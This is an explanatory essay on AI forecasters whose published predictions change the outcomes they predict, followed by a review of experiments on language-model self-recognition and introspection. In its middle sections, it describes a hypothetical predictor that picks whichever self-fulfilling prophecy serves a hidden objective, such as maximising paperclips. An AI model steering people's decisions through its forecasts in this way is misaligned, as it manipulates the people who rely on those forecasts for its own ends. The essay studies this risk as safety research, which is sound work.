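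One is a belief that some forecaster is always right. Suppose Sentinel's world knowledge includes a forecaster whose predictions always seem to come true, and Sentinel drafts an account of the future and revises it until the parts are consistent. In its first draft, the forecaster announces a 30% chance that a bank will fail. If depositors react as before, so that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the announcement makes the chance 38%. This contradicts the forecaster's perfect record, so Sentinel changes the announcement to 38%, which makes the chance 43%, and so on until both figures reach 50%. The forecaster might be Sentinel itself or a rival at another institution. Maxwell concluded that removing a predictor's information about itself wouldn't prevent this if it still had information about such a forecaster or predicted that one would exist.

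In reply to a reader, Maxwell described two machines, A and B. A has good evidence that B is extremely accurate and that an important person will soon ask B a question and act on the answer. A therefore rejects accounts in which B gives no forecast or a wrong one. But each change to B's forecast changes the person's decision, which may require another change to the forecast. Maxwell noticed while writing this that it might not work, because fixing one part of the account could spoil another. He still thought a good search would tend to end at a fixed point, where the forecast is right even after the person acts on it, since accounts in which B is right would be among the most plausible.

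Repeated use can have the same effect. Suppose Sentinel's inputs include the last published forecast, and depositors respond to the latest one. Each time, Sentinel predicts how depositors will react to the last forecast and publishes the result. Starting from 90%, the forecast approaches 50% by the same steps as under yearly retraining, but only the inputs change. Two frozen models that contain no information about themselves could produce the same sequence if they alternated and each treated the other's forecast as a fact about the world.

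Even a predictor that simulates itself might reach a fixed point. Maxwell imagined one that simulates a version of itself with less computing power, which simulates a still weaker version, until the innermost one crashes. Each level then predicts how the world would react to the forecast from the level below. If the outcome shifts by 0.6 points for each point the forecast shifts, then after ten levels an innermost guess that was 50 percentage points from the fixed point would end up 0.3 points away.

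As a remedy, Maxwell proposed asking the model for a forecast on the assumption that people will ignore both it and the forecasts of any other very accurate predictor. Sentinel would then answer 30%, the failure rate if no forecast is published. This remedy depends on the model answering the question as posed, because Maxwell only adds the assumption to the question. Stuart Armstrong's oracle, by contrast, is trained on cases in which nobody sees the answer.

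### The box on the desk

Maxwell awarded his prize to a commenter called Bunthut, who had described how a crude belief about a forecaster could make itself true. In a comment on Maxwell's first post, Bunthut imagined a predictor that believes the metal box on your desk will make whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The box is the predictor, but the predictor doesn't need to know that.

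You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. The predictor infers that this depends on how much effort you put into protecting them, which depends on the box's answer. From its description of the box, it infers that the box will give the lowest probability that would come true once you heard it, because that answer would lead you to keep the most paper records and so use the most paperclips. Since hearing this answer makes it come true, it is also the correct forecast, and the predictor outputs it.

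This avoids Maxwell's objection that a predictor can't know its own forecast in advance, because the rough description replaces a full simulation. The description is also accurate, because the predictor's output follows from it.

In the bank-run example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate if announced. If a newspaper AI's world knowledge includes the belief that the newspaper's forecaster always gives the most alarming forecast that will come true, the AI would announce 90%. If it instead includes the belief that the forecaster always gives the most reassuring forecast that will come true, the AI would announce 10%. Either forecast would be accurate and would add a case to the record that seems to confirm the belief behind it. An archive from before the newspaper had a forecaster contains nothing that could correct either belief.

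Bunthut didn't explain why a model would acquire such an odd belief about paperclips. Milder expectations about AI systems are easier to explain, since Tice and colleagues' experiments showed that models can learn them from ordinary documents. The example also requires the model to work out which answers would come true and to have an accurate description of its audience.

Bunthut suggested asking only what will happen if you take a particular action immediately, before any new information can reach you. The answer then can't affect whether you take the action. This doesn't help when many people act on their own forecasts. Bunthut suspected they would need to coordinate.

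### The oracle game

These examples all depend on a particular way of reasoning. Treutlein and Hudson give a more general account of a model that reports its beliefs honestly and understands its influence. They divide it into two parts, which play a game:

- The reporting part chooses a forecast p to get the best expected score S(p, q), taking the belief q as given.
- The world-modelling part chooses the belief q to minimise ½(f(p) − q)², taking the forecast p as given.

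In a Nash equilibrium, neither part can do better by changing only its own choice. Under a strictly proper score, the best report p for a given belief q is p = q. The best belief for a given report is q = f(p). Both conditions hold exactly when q = p = f(p), so the equilibria are the fixed points of f.

A false forecast doesn't last in Sentinel, even if it scores well. If Sentinel starts by reporting a 100% chance of failure, its world-modelling part sets the belief to 80%, the real chance of failure after that announcement. With the belief held at 80%, a report of 100% has an expected squared error of 0.20 and a report of 80% has 0.16, so the report falls to 80%. The belief then falls to 68%, the report falls to match it, and this repeats until both settle at 50%.

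Treutlein and Hudson suggest that training on historical data could produce a model of this kind. Such training rewards an accurate world model and reports that match it, but not choosing a report for its effect on the belief, because no report changed any outcome in the records. If the reporting part could choose first, anticipating how the belief would respond, Sentinel would publish a false 0% or 100%. Training on the archive doesn't guarantee the safer arrangement, though, and Treutlein and Hudson warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective on new cases. The two parts may also be only a way of describing one network.

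### Which fixed point?

When several forecasts would come true, nothing in the game favours the one that is easiest to predict. Suppose the depositors of another bank react so that

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.4)(p − 0.7)(p − 0.95).

Forecasts of 40%, 70% and 95% are then all correct. The expected log loss is 0.67 at 40% and 0.20 at 95%, where failure is nearly certain. Yet a model at 40% won't switch to 95%, because neither part of it compares the two equilibria. The reporting part evaluates each alternative with the belief fixed at 40%, which gives a report of 95% an expected loss of 1.82. The world-modelling part compares its belief with the real chance after a report of 40%, which is also 40%.

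Which forecast the model reaches depends on its first draft and how it revises it. If the two parts take turns, any first draft below 70% ends at 40%, and any above 70% ends at 95%. A first draft based on a balance sheet might be 50% in a quiet week and 75% after some bad news, so the news could determine what happens to the bank by changing the forecast.

Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than a model that selects the outcome with the best score. They seem right about this, since a model of that kind would push the bank towards near-certain failure. An honest forecast also gives people better information for their decisions. But a fixed point that nobody chose can still do harm, even when it is the only one, as with Sentinel's 50%. For this reason, Treutlein and Hudson think the safest oracles would predict only what they can't influence.

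In comments on Maxwell's first post, Demski pointed out that a system that explicitly computes fixed points has to select one somehow, and some other objective could influence that choice. Bunthut's paperclip example shows how little that would take. A system that doesn't compute fixed points doesn't make this choice, though it may still drift to a fixed point.

### When a model reads its own words

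A language model affects its own later predictions even if nobody reads its output, because it predicts each new word from the words it has already written. In its training data, people wrote the earlier words, and they often knew something that the text doesn't state.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert has been told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told. In these records the opened box always holds the prize, so the model correctly learns to expect a prize whichever box is chosen.

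Now suppose the model chooses. It has no information about which box is better, so it picks box 1 with probability ½. It then predicts the prize with certainty, just as it would after an expert's choice, but the real chance is still ½. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what follows. After watching an expert, the model should update by

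P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor represents what the expert's choice reveals about θ. When the model chose the action without knowing θ, the choice reveals nothing, so that factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) means that someone set the action from outside the process that generated the records. When the action is set this way in the example with two boxes, each box keeps its probability of ½ until the model sees what is inside.

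The model can keep making this error despite direct evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time, and the other four pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing.

| How the model treats its own choice | Probability that machine 3 is best, before | After losing on it |
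|---|---|---|
| As an expert's choice | 20% | 33% |
| As an intervention | 20% | 8% |

If the model treats its choice as an expert's, it becomes more confident in machine 3 even after losing, because the supposed endorsement outweighs the loss. In two of three sample runs of this kind, the model settled on the wrong machine, and in one of them it played the same poor machine in 19 of 20 rounds. In three runs with interventions, it tried more machines and by the end was mostly playing the best one.

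A model can also make a self-fulfilling prediction when it generates text. For example, a model might be trained on notices from bank branches in which "Closed" is always followed by "permanently", all written by people who knew whether the branch had closed. If the model writes a notice about a branch it knows nothing about, it begins with "Closed" half the time. It then writes "permanently" with certainty, and if someone asks where customers should go, it may recommend another branch. The rest of the text treats the branch as closed because of the first word, whether or not the branch has actually closed.

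Ortega and colleagues show that more recorded text won't generally solve this. If the model's choice differs from the one in the record, the record doesn't show what would have followed. Another record that begins with the model's choice may come from a writer who knew something different. They propose letting the model act, continuing from its action, and having an expert show at each step what they would have done. Training then penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's actions, which a fixed dataset can't provide. The problem is small when the context reveals the hidden fact, for instance if the prompt lists the open branches.

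A self-model would help *prevent* this kind of self-fulfilling error. To avoid the error, the model needs to distinguish its own uninformed guesses from words an informed writer chose. Teacher forcing in training doesn't reward this distinction, because every earlier word comes from the data.

### Do language models continue their own errors?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the researchers named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this test, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, completed fewer than half of its 15-turn runs without an error. If a model were 99% accurate on every turn, its chance of completing a run with no errors would fall below half after about 69 turns.

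To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even after a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, so the drop wasn't just a wrong total being carried forward. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reasoned at length before answering were unaffected. Sinha and colleagues suggest the effect comes from next-word training, since in recorded text a passage full of mistakes usually continues with more. In Ortega's terms, the errors are evidence about a hidden fact, namely how careful the writer is.

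A single answer can also affect a model's next one. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Marcus Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He set the first answer to "Yes" or "No" and measured how this shifted the second. Removing one direction from the models' activations eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model, while removing a random direction left most of it. The three base models also showed the effect, so it doesn't depend on post-training. However, the main test told models to answer as a randomly selected adult in a survey. A real person's first answer reveals something about their other opinions, so some consistency is the right prediction in that test.

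The effect is harder to excuse in reasoning tasks, because they have correct answers. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight such tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%, and that new attempts contained errors with a similar structure. The effect persisted even when models received outside feedback or correctly checked the earlier work. By contrast, reasoning protected models on running totals, perhaps because a model can look up each number in the list, whereas the context of a hard problem contains nothing that settles the answer as clearly.

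Mistakes by others can also mislead a model. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solved each problem with and without errors in the conversation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on spatial puzzles, the correlation between the two rates was 0.73 after two incorrect assistant turns and 0.70 after one user error. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on science questions, the correlation fell from 0.30 after two incorrect assistant turns to about zero after ten, so how often it normally solved a problem no longer predicted how often it solved that problem after the errors. Both kinds of error matter, which fits Ortega's account that the model fails to treat its own words separately.

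An error in a model's reasoning doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, though. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step of reasoning that had led to a correct answer and made the model continue from there. It still reached the right answer in 72% of cases, openly correcting the error in 27% and silently bypassing it in 45%. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested had some ability to recover. Errors still seriously hurt the performance of all of them except R1, a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

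Fixed data seem poorly suited to teaching this skill. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into worked solutions and trained models to notice and correct them. Performance barely improved, and a model that caught its own mistake often repeated it. The artificial mistakes differed from the models' own, which the researchers think helps explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs has worked better.

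## What do experiments on language models show about where self-knowledge comes from?

A fixed dataset can't include the finished model's own writing, and training on it doesn't reward the model for connecting anything in the text with itself. Self-knowledge should therefore be weak in base models and grow once training includes the model's own outputs, as post-training often does.

Base models may still have some knowledge of their own behaviour. They are often well calibrated, and they can learn a lot about AI systems from documents. But they should be poor at identifying which text or behaviour is their own.

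The most direct test compares a base model with its post-trained version, but post-training also teaches a model to answer questions. A base model asked whether it wrote a paragraph may continue the document with another question, or with whatever a character in such a dialogue would say. Post-training also gives an assistant ready-made statements about itself, which it can repeat whether or not they are accurate. So a convincing test shouldn't depend on fluent answers, and it should cover facts that no training example could have supplied.

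### Recognising one's own writing

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each version wrote news summaries, answers based on Wikipedia passages, and continuations of documents. The researchers then showed each version one text at a time, with the original instructions, and asked whether it had written the text.

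The score was how often the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human's text for the same task. Guessing would score 50%. A general tendency to say yes wouldn't improve the score, because it would raise both probabilities.

| Type of text | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
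| Answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of documents | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model beat chance on every type except the Wikipedia answers, where its lead was not statistically significant. The base model did not beat chance on any type.

In another version of the test, the model saw two texts and picked the one it had written. The chat model relied partly on length, since its texts were usually longer than the human ones. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it could still tell its own writing from a human's, but it mostly lost the ability to tell it from other chat models' writing. It may therefore have learned how AI assistants write in general rather than how it writes itself. Its own texts were also usually more predictable to it than human ones, but predictability correlated only weakly with its answers (at most 0.16).

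Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model learned its own style through exposure to its own outputs during post-training. How the models used text length gives this some support. Both the base and chat models treated length as a clue, but only the chat model used it correctly. The base model guessed that longer texts were someone else's, even though its own were longer. However, the study compared two models that differ in everything post-training changed, and didn't vary exposure separately.

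The base model may also have had some of the relevant information. The researchers found a direction in the chat model's activations that, when added, could make the model claim to have written any test text. Removing this direction cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. In the base model, activity along the same direction was higher for the model's texts than for human ones, but it predicted the answer only in the chat model. Post-training seems to have connected this existing signal to claims of authorship.

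### Recognition without a question

Researchers can avoid the problem of base models answering questions badly by not asking any. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain a model is about the next word while it reads a text. They used entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum covers every possible next word and p is the word's probability. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 0.69 if it is evenly split between two words.

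The researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 replies that it and four other chat models had written to the same 20 prompts. Its entropy was clearly lowest on its own replies. Llama's replies might have been easier for any model to predict, so the researchers repeated the test with each of the five models as the reader. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text, even when the researchers told all five to write like a pirate.

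The effect grew with model size, from close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. This may help explain why the small Llama model had trouble telling its own trimmed texts from those of other assistants, although the two studies measured different things.

The base version of Llama showed no such gap, but the comparison is imperfect because the "own" text came from the chat version. A test on OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, avoided this problem by giving each version text that it had written itself. The base version again showed essentially no effect. This is stronger evidence for the prediction than the answers to the authorship questions, because the base model didn't have to follow an instruction.

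A model can show the effect without representing who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to a representation of how surprising the latest word was, given the model's earlier predictions. After unsurprising words, the model becomes more certain about what follows. For example, if it gives each word of its own reply a probability of 90% and each word of another model's reply 30%, its log loss per word is 0.11 on its own reply and 1.20 on the other. The words of its own reply are less surprising, so it becomes more certain while reading them.

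The base model has a weaker form of this mechanism, and training on a fixed dataset could select for it. A document that has been easy to predict so far, such as a standard contract, will probably stay easy to predict, so a model that becomes more confident while reading it gets a lower loss. Post-training greatly strengthens the mechanism, but the base model may have learned it without training on any text it generated.

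G. and Lindsey also found that chat models have largely settled on a topic before writing the first word of a reply to an open-ended prompt, while base models have not. When the researchers began the reply on a different topic, the chat model's entropy rose. The difference between chat and base models could reflect better self-prediction, but post-training also makes the behaviour easier to predict. A base model could continue an open-ended prompt as many different writers would, so its uncertainty about the topic may be correct. An assistant that nearly always chooses the same topic needs much less self-knowledge to predict its choice.

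### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can after both have been trained on the same records of that behaviour. They asked, for example, what the second character of the model's reply to a certain prompt would be. The model had to answer without writing out the reply or any reasoning, and they checked its answer by running the prompt separately.

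Researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1) |

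Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the advantage in both directions. In a separate test that varied the amount of data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, so it didn't simply need more records of Llama. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

The fine-tuned models could also estimate how often they would give each answer. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should estimate a 70% chance that the second character is "a". Llama's average error on such estimates fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points after training on its own behaviour. Training GPT-4o on Llama's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3 points. The training examples recorded only the most likely answer, so neither model could have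 copied the probabilities from them.

The study shows that ordinary post-training isn't enough for this skill. GPT-4o had already been post-trained as an assistant before the experiment, but its accuracy was 32.6%, only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer. The skill appeared after explicit training on the model's own behaviour, which fits the prediction. The study had no base models, so it doesn't test what difference post-training makes.

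Even after training, the models' ability to predict their own behavior was narrow. They couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a reply. Llama predicted whether hints or a user's doubts would change its own answers with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better, with 76.5% accuracy. The training didn't consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, or a model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself.

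Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their reply internally and read off the requested property. This would explain why the models fail on long replies, which they can't generate inside a single prediction. It would also be a limited form of the reuse Hubinger expected, because the machinery that produces an answer would also help predict it.

A rival explanation is that Llama predicts itself well because no other model in the experiment closely resembles it. To control for this, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. The set included base and chat versions of the same model, and models that differ only in their random starting parameters.

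For a pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, they measured a model's direct preference as

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

If the model assigns S₁ four times the probability of the other sentence, the difference in natural log probability is 1.39. The researchers also asked the model in words which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If the model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

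The correlation between a model's answers and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. On grammar, a model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than those of its base or chat counterpart or of a version with a different random start. The researchers also found no special self-access in a simpler task, choosing between two possible next words, even when the text was nonsense and had no right answer. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so misunderstanding the questions can't fully explain the result.

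Song and colleagues argue that Binder's comparison of Llama with GPT-4o doesn't control for similarity. Another of Binder's experiments partly does, because it compares a model's predictions with the behaviour of two very similar versions of that model. The researchers took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

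The two studies also differ in that Binder's trained its models to predict themselves and Song's did not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, contrasts the two results and calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. Song's study offers little support for the prediction about base models, because it included both kinds of model but found no self-access to compare. General knowledge of similar systems can also explain many self-descriptions, as in Blandfort and Pawar's tests.

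### Games that reward knowing one's limits

Researchers can also test a model's self-knowledge through its decisions, much as psychologists test animals that can't describe their own confidence. Ackerman (2025) did this with two games in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. It has already seen how well the teammate does on similar questions, and its goal is to maximise the team's correct answers. A model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should pass those questions to the teammate.

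A model could also skip questions that merely look difficult. Ackerman therefore measured how well a model's earlier test results predicted its decisions after controlling for each question's topic, length, share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For models whose probabilities are available, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

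Many of the 17 models still passed more often on questions they had got wrong, but the correlation that remained after these controls was never above 0.3. Some models are confident when they are wrong, so Ackerman also used the entropy of their earlier answers as a measure of internal uncertainty. The correlation with entropy reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, so uncertainty accounted for at most about a quarter (the correlation squared) of the remaining variation in decisions. Surface clues often mattered as much or more, and models sometimes misread them. For example, several models were more likely to pass on factual questions with numerical answers, although they answered those more accurately than average.

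The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has already answered, but not its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid that answer. In a comparison version, Ackerman told the model only that its earlier response had been lost in transmission.

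Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but the increase was at most about half what it should have been. They might have done this by guessing, choosing an implausible option or making their answers more random. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only models whose results none of these strategies could explain on either set of multiple-choice questions.

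These OpenAI models didn't stand out in the Delegate Game, where OpenAI's models strongly tended to answer questions themselves. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's accuracy above what either player could achieve alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. The two skills therefore seem partly separate. Ackerman suspects that differences in post-training explain some of the variation between companies' models.

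The results fit the prediction but don't test it, because none of the models was a base model. The uncertainty could come from ordinary prediction training, since base models already have calibrated probabilities. Post-training might teach a model to use that uncertainty in a decision, or only to understand the game.

### Injected concepts

In these games, researchers can only estimate a model's internal state from its earlier answers. Another method is to alter the state and ask the model whether it notices. Lindsey (2026) calls this method "concept injection" in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025.

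To find the pattern for "bread", for example, the researcher records a model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts its average activations for other words. The researcher then tells the model that someone may inject a thought, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. While the model answers, the researcher adds the pattern to its activations. A response counts only if the model reports an injection before it names the concept, because otherwise the model could infer the injection from its own unusual reply.

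At the best injection strength and position in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A pattern that made the model more inclined to say yes would produce the same success rate, so Lindsey also injected the patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally says no. The injections didn't make it say yes more often.

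Lindsey also put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and later asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. The model seems to have used its earlier activations to decide whether the output was its own. Ortega and colleagues want models to make a similar distinction between their own choices and words that came from somewhere else.

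### Noticing a thought or noticing something odd?

Others disagree about what these tests measure. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections into the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 raised its preference for "Yes" equally on the introspection question and on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The two increases had a correlation of 0.999. In a model this small, a general shift towards saying yes explains the apparent detection.

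A single "say yes" direction explains the results in larger models less well. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. If detection depended on one such direction, pushing the model's activations one way might trigger a report, but pushing them the opposite way should not. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both pushes triggered a report in 23.3% of cases. The researchers also found groups of internal features that respond to different disturbances and suppress the model's default answer of "No".

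The model may still notice only that something is odd. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts and argue that models can detect a disturbance without being able to identify the concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which a prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these prompts as injections, even when told to distinguish the two.

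Singh and colleagues compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. Such a program could be accurate without representing its own state as a state. They make a similar criticism of experiments in which a model predicts labels computed from its activations, because simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models. They accept that Binder's models may have had privileged access, since another model couldn't match their predictions, but think that simulating one's own answer is not the same as monitoring the process that produces it.

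Their standard is stricter than a prediction loss requires. A model that lowers its loss by simulating its own answer has predicted its own behavior, even if it doesn't represent the simulation. But their criticism limits what injection tests can show about self-identification, because a model could detect that its activations are unusual without identifying itself with anything it knows about in the world.

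### Does the ability start in post-training?

Lindsey tried the injection test on several base models. They often reported injections when there hadn't been any, and none had a higher rate of correct detections than of false ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found the same in the base version of Gemma 3, which reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one.

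These comparisons test the prediction, but a base model may treat the question as part of a story. In recorded text, a character who hears about injected thoughts and is asked whether one is present might well say yes. The post-trained Gemma also made false reports when asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. Post-training may therefore change, among other things, whether the model answers as itself or as a character in a story.

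*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that almost always denied being injected, although its internal activations contained clear signs of detection. Giving it a document beforehand that argued AI introspection is possible raised correct detections from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false ones by only 0.6 percentage points. The model was not a base model, but the result shows that a lack of reports doesn't prove the underlying information is missing.

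Post-training can hide detections. When researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from zero to 7.3%. They think post-training teaches assistants to deny having thoughts, which suppresses both true and false reports. A comparison of a base model with an assistant therefore combines at least two changes, one in what the model can detect and one in how readily it reports a detection.

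### Does the model need its own outputs?

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from several stages of training, so researchers can see when each ability appears. Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning comes last and rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check.

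In G. and Lindsey's entropy test, the OLMo 3 model first became more certain on its own text than on other models' text after supervised fine-tuning, but only when the text appeared as the assistant's reply. Elsewhere it was less certain on its own text. DPO extended the effect to text without the assistant's label, and reinforcement learning modestly widened the gap.

In the injection test, evidence of self-knowledge first appears at a different stage of training. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 detected injections no better after supervised fine-tuning than as a base model, and could first tell them from ordinary trials after DPO. To find out why, the researchers gave the fine-tuned version several kinds of extra training on 5,000 pairs of replies.

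| Training | Correct detections minus false ones (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −11.5 |
| Extra fine-tuning on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |

Training on the preferred replies alone didn't help, so the contrast between good and bad replies seems to matter. The subject of the replies mattered much less, since training on any one subject produced some ability and no single subject was necessary.

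These results support the claim that base models are weak at recognising themselves, but count against the claim that a model has to train on its own outputs. G. and Lindsey describe both supervised fine-tuning and DPO as "off-policy", meaning that the training text doesn't come from the current version of the model. Only the reinforcement learning stage used the model's own fresh answers. Because that stage came last, these comparisons can't show what effect it would have had alone.

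A weaker form of Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation could still hold. Supervised fine-tuning makes an assistant write like its examples, so those examples resemble the finished assistant's writing even if a person or another model wrote them. The assistant could therefore learn its future style without training on anything it wrote. A base model has no comparable style to learn, because it imitates everyone in its corpus. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's turns may instead make the model more confident in those turns. The mechanism that raises confidence after unsurprising words would then raise it further.

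Neither explanation accounts for injection detection, since no reply in the preference data described altered activations and the training didn't reward the model for noticing them. The ability may be a side effect of learning to distinguish good replies from bad ones. If so, post-training can produce some forms of self-monitoring that neither the original prediction loss nor exposure to the model's own text explains.

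None of these experiments varied only the source of the post-training text. Researchers could do so by training one copy of a base model on its own selected replies and a second copy on equally good replies from a different model, then showing each copy both sets of writing. If exposure to its own outputs matters, the first copy should recognise its writing more reliably than the second. If learning a distinctive style is enough, both copies should learn to recognise their own writing, and the second might also mistake the other model's replies for its own.
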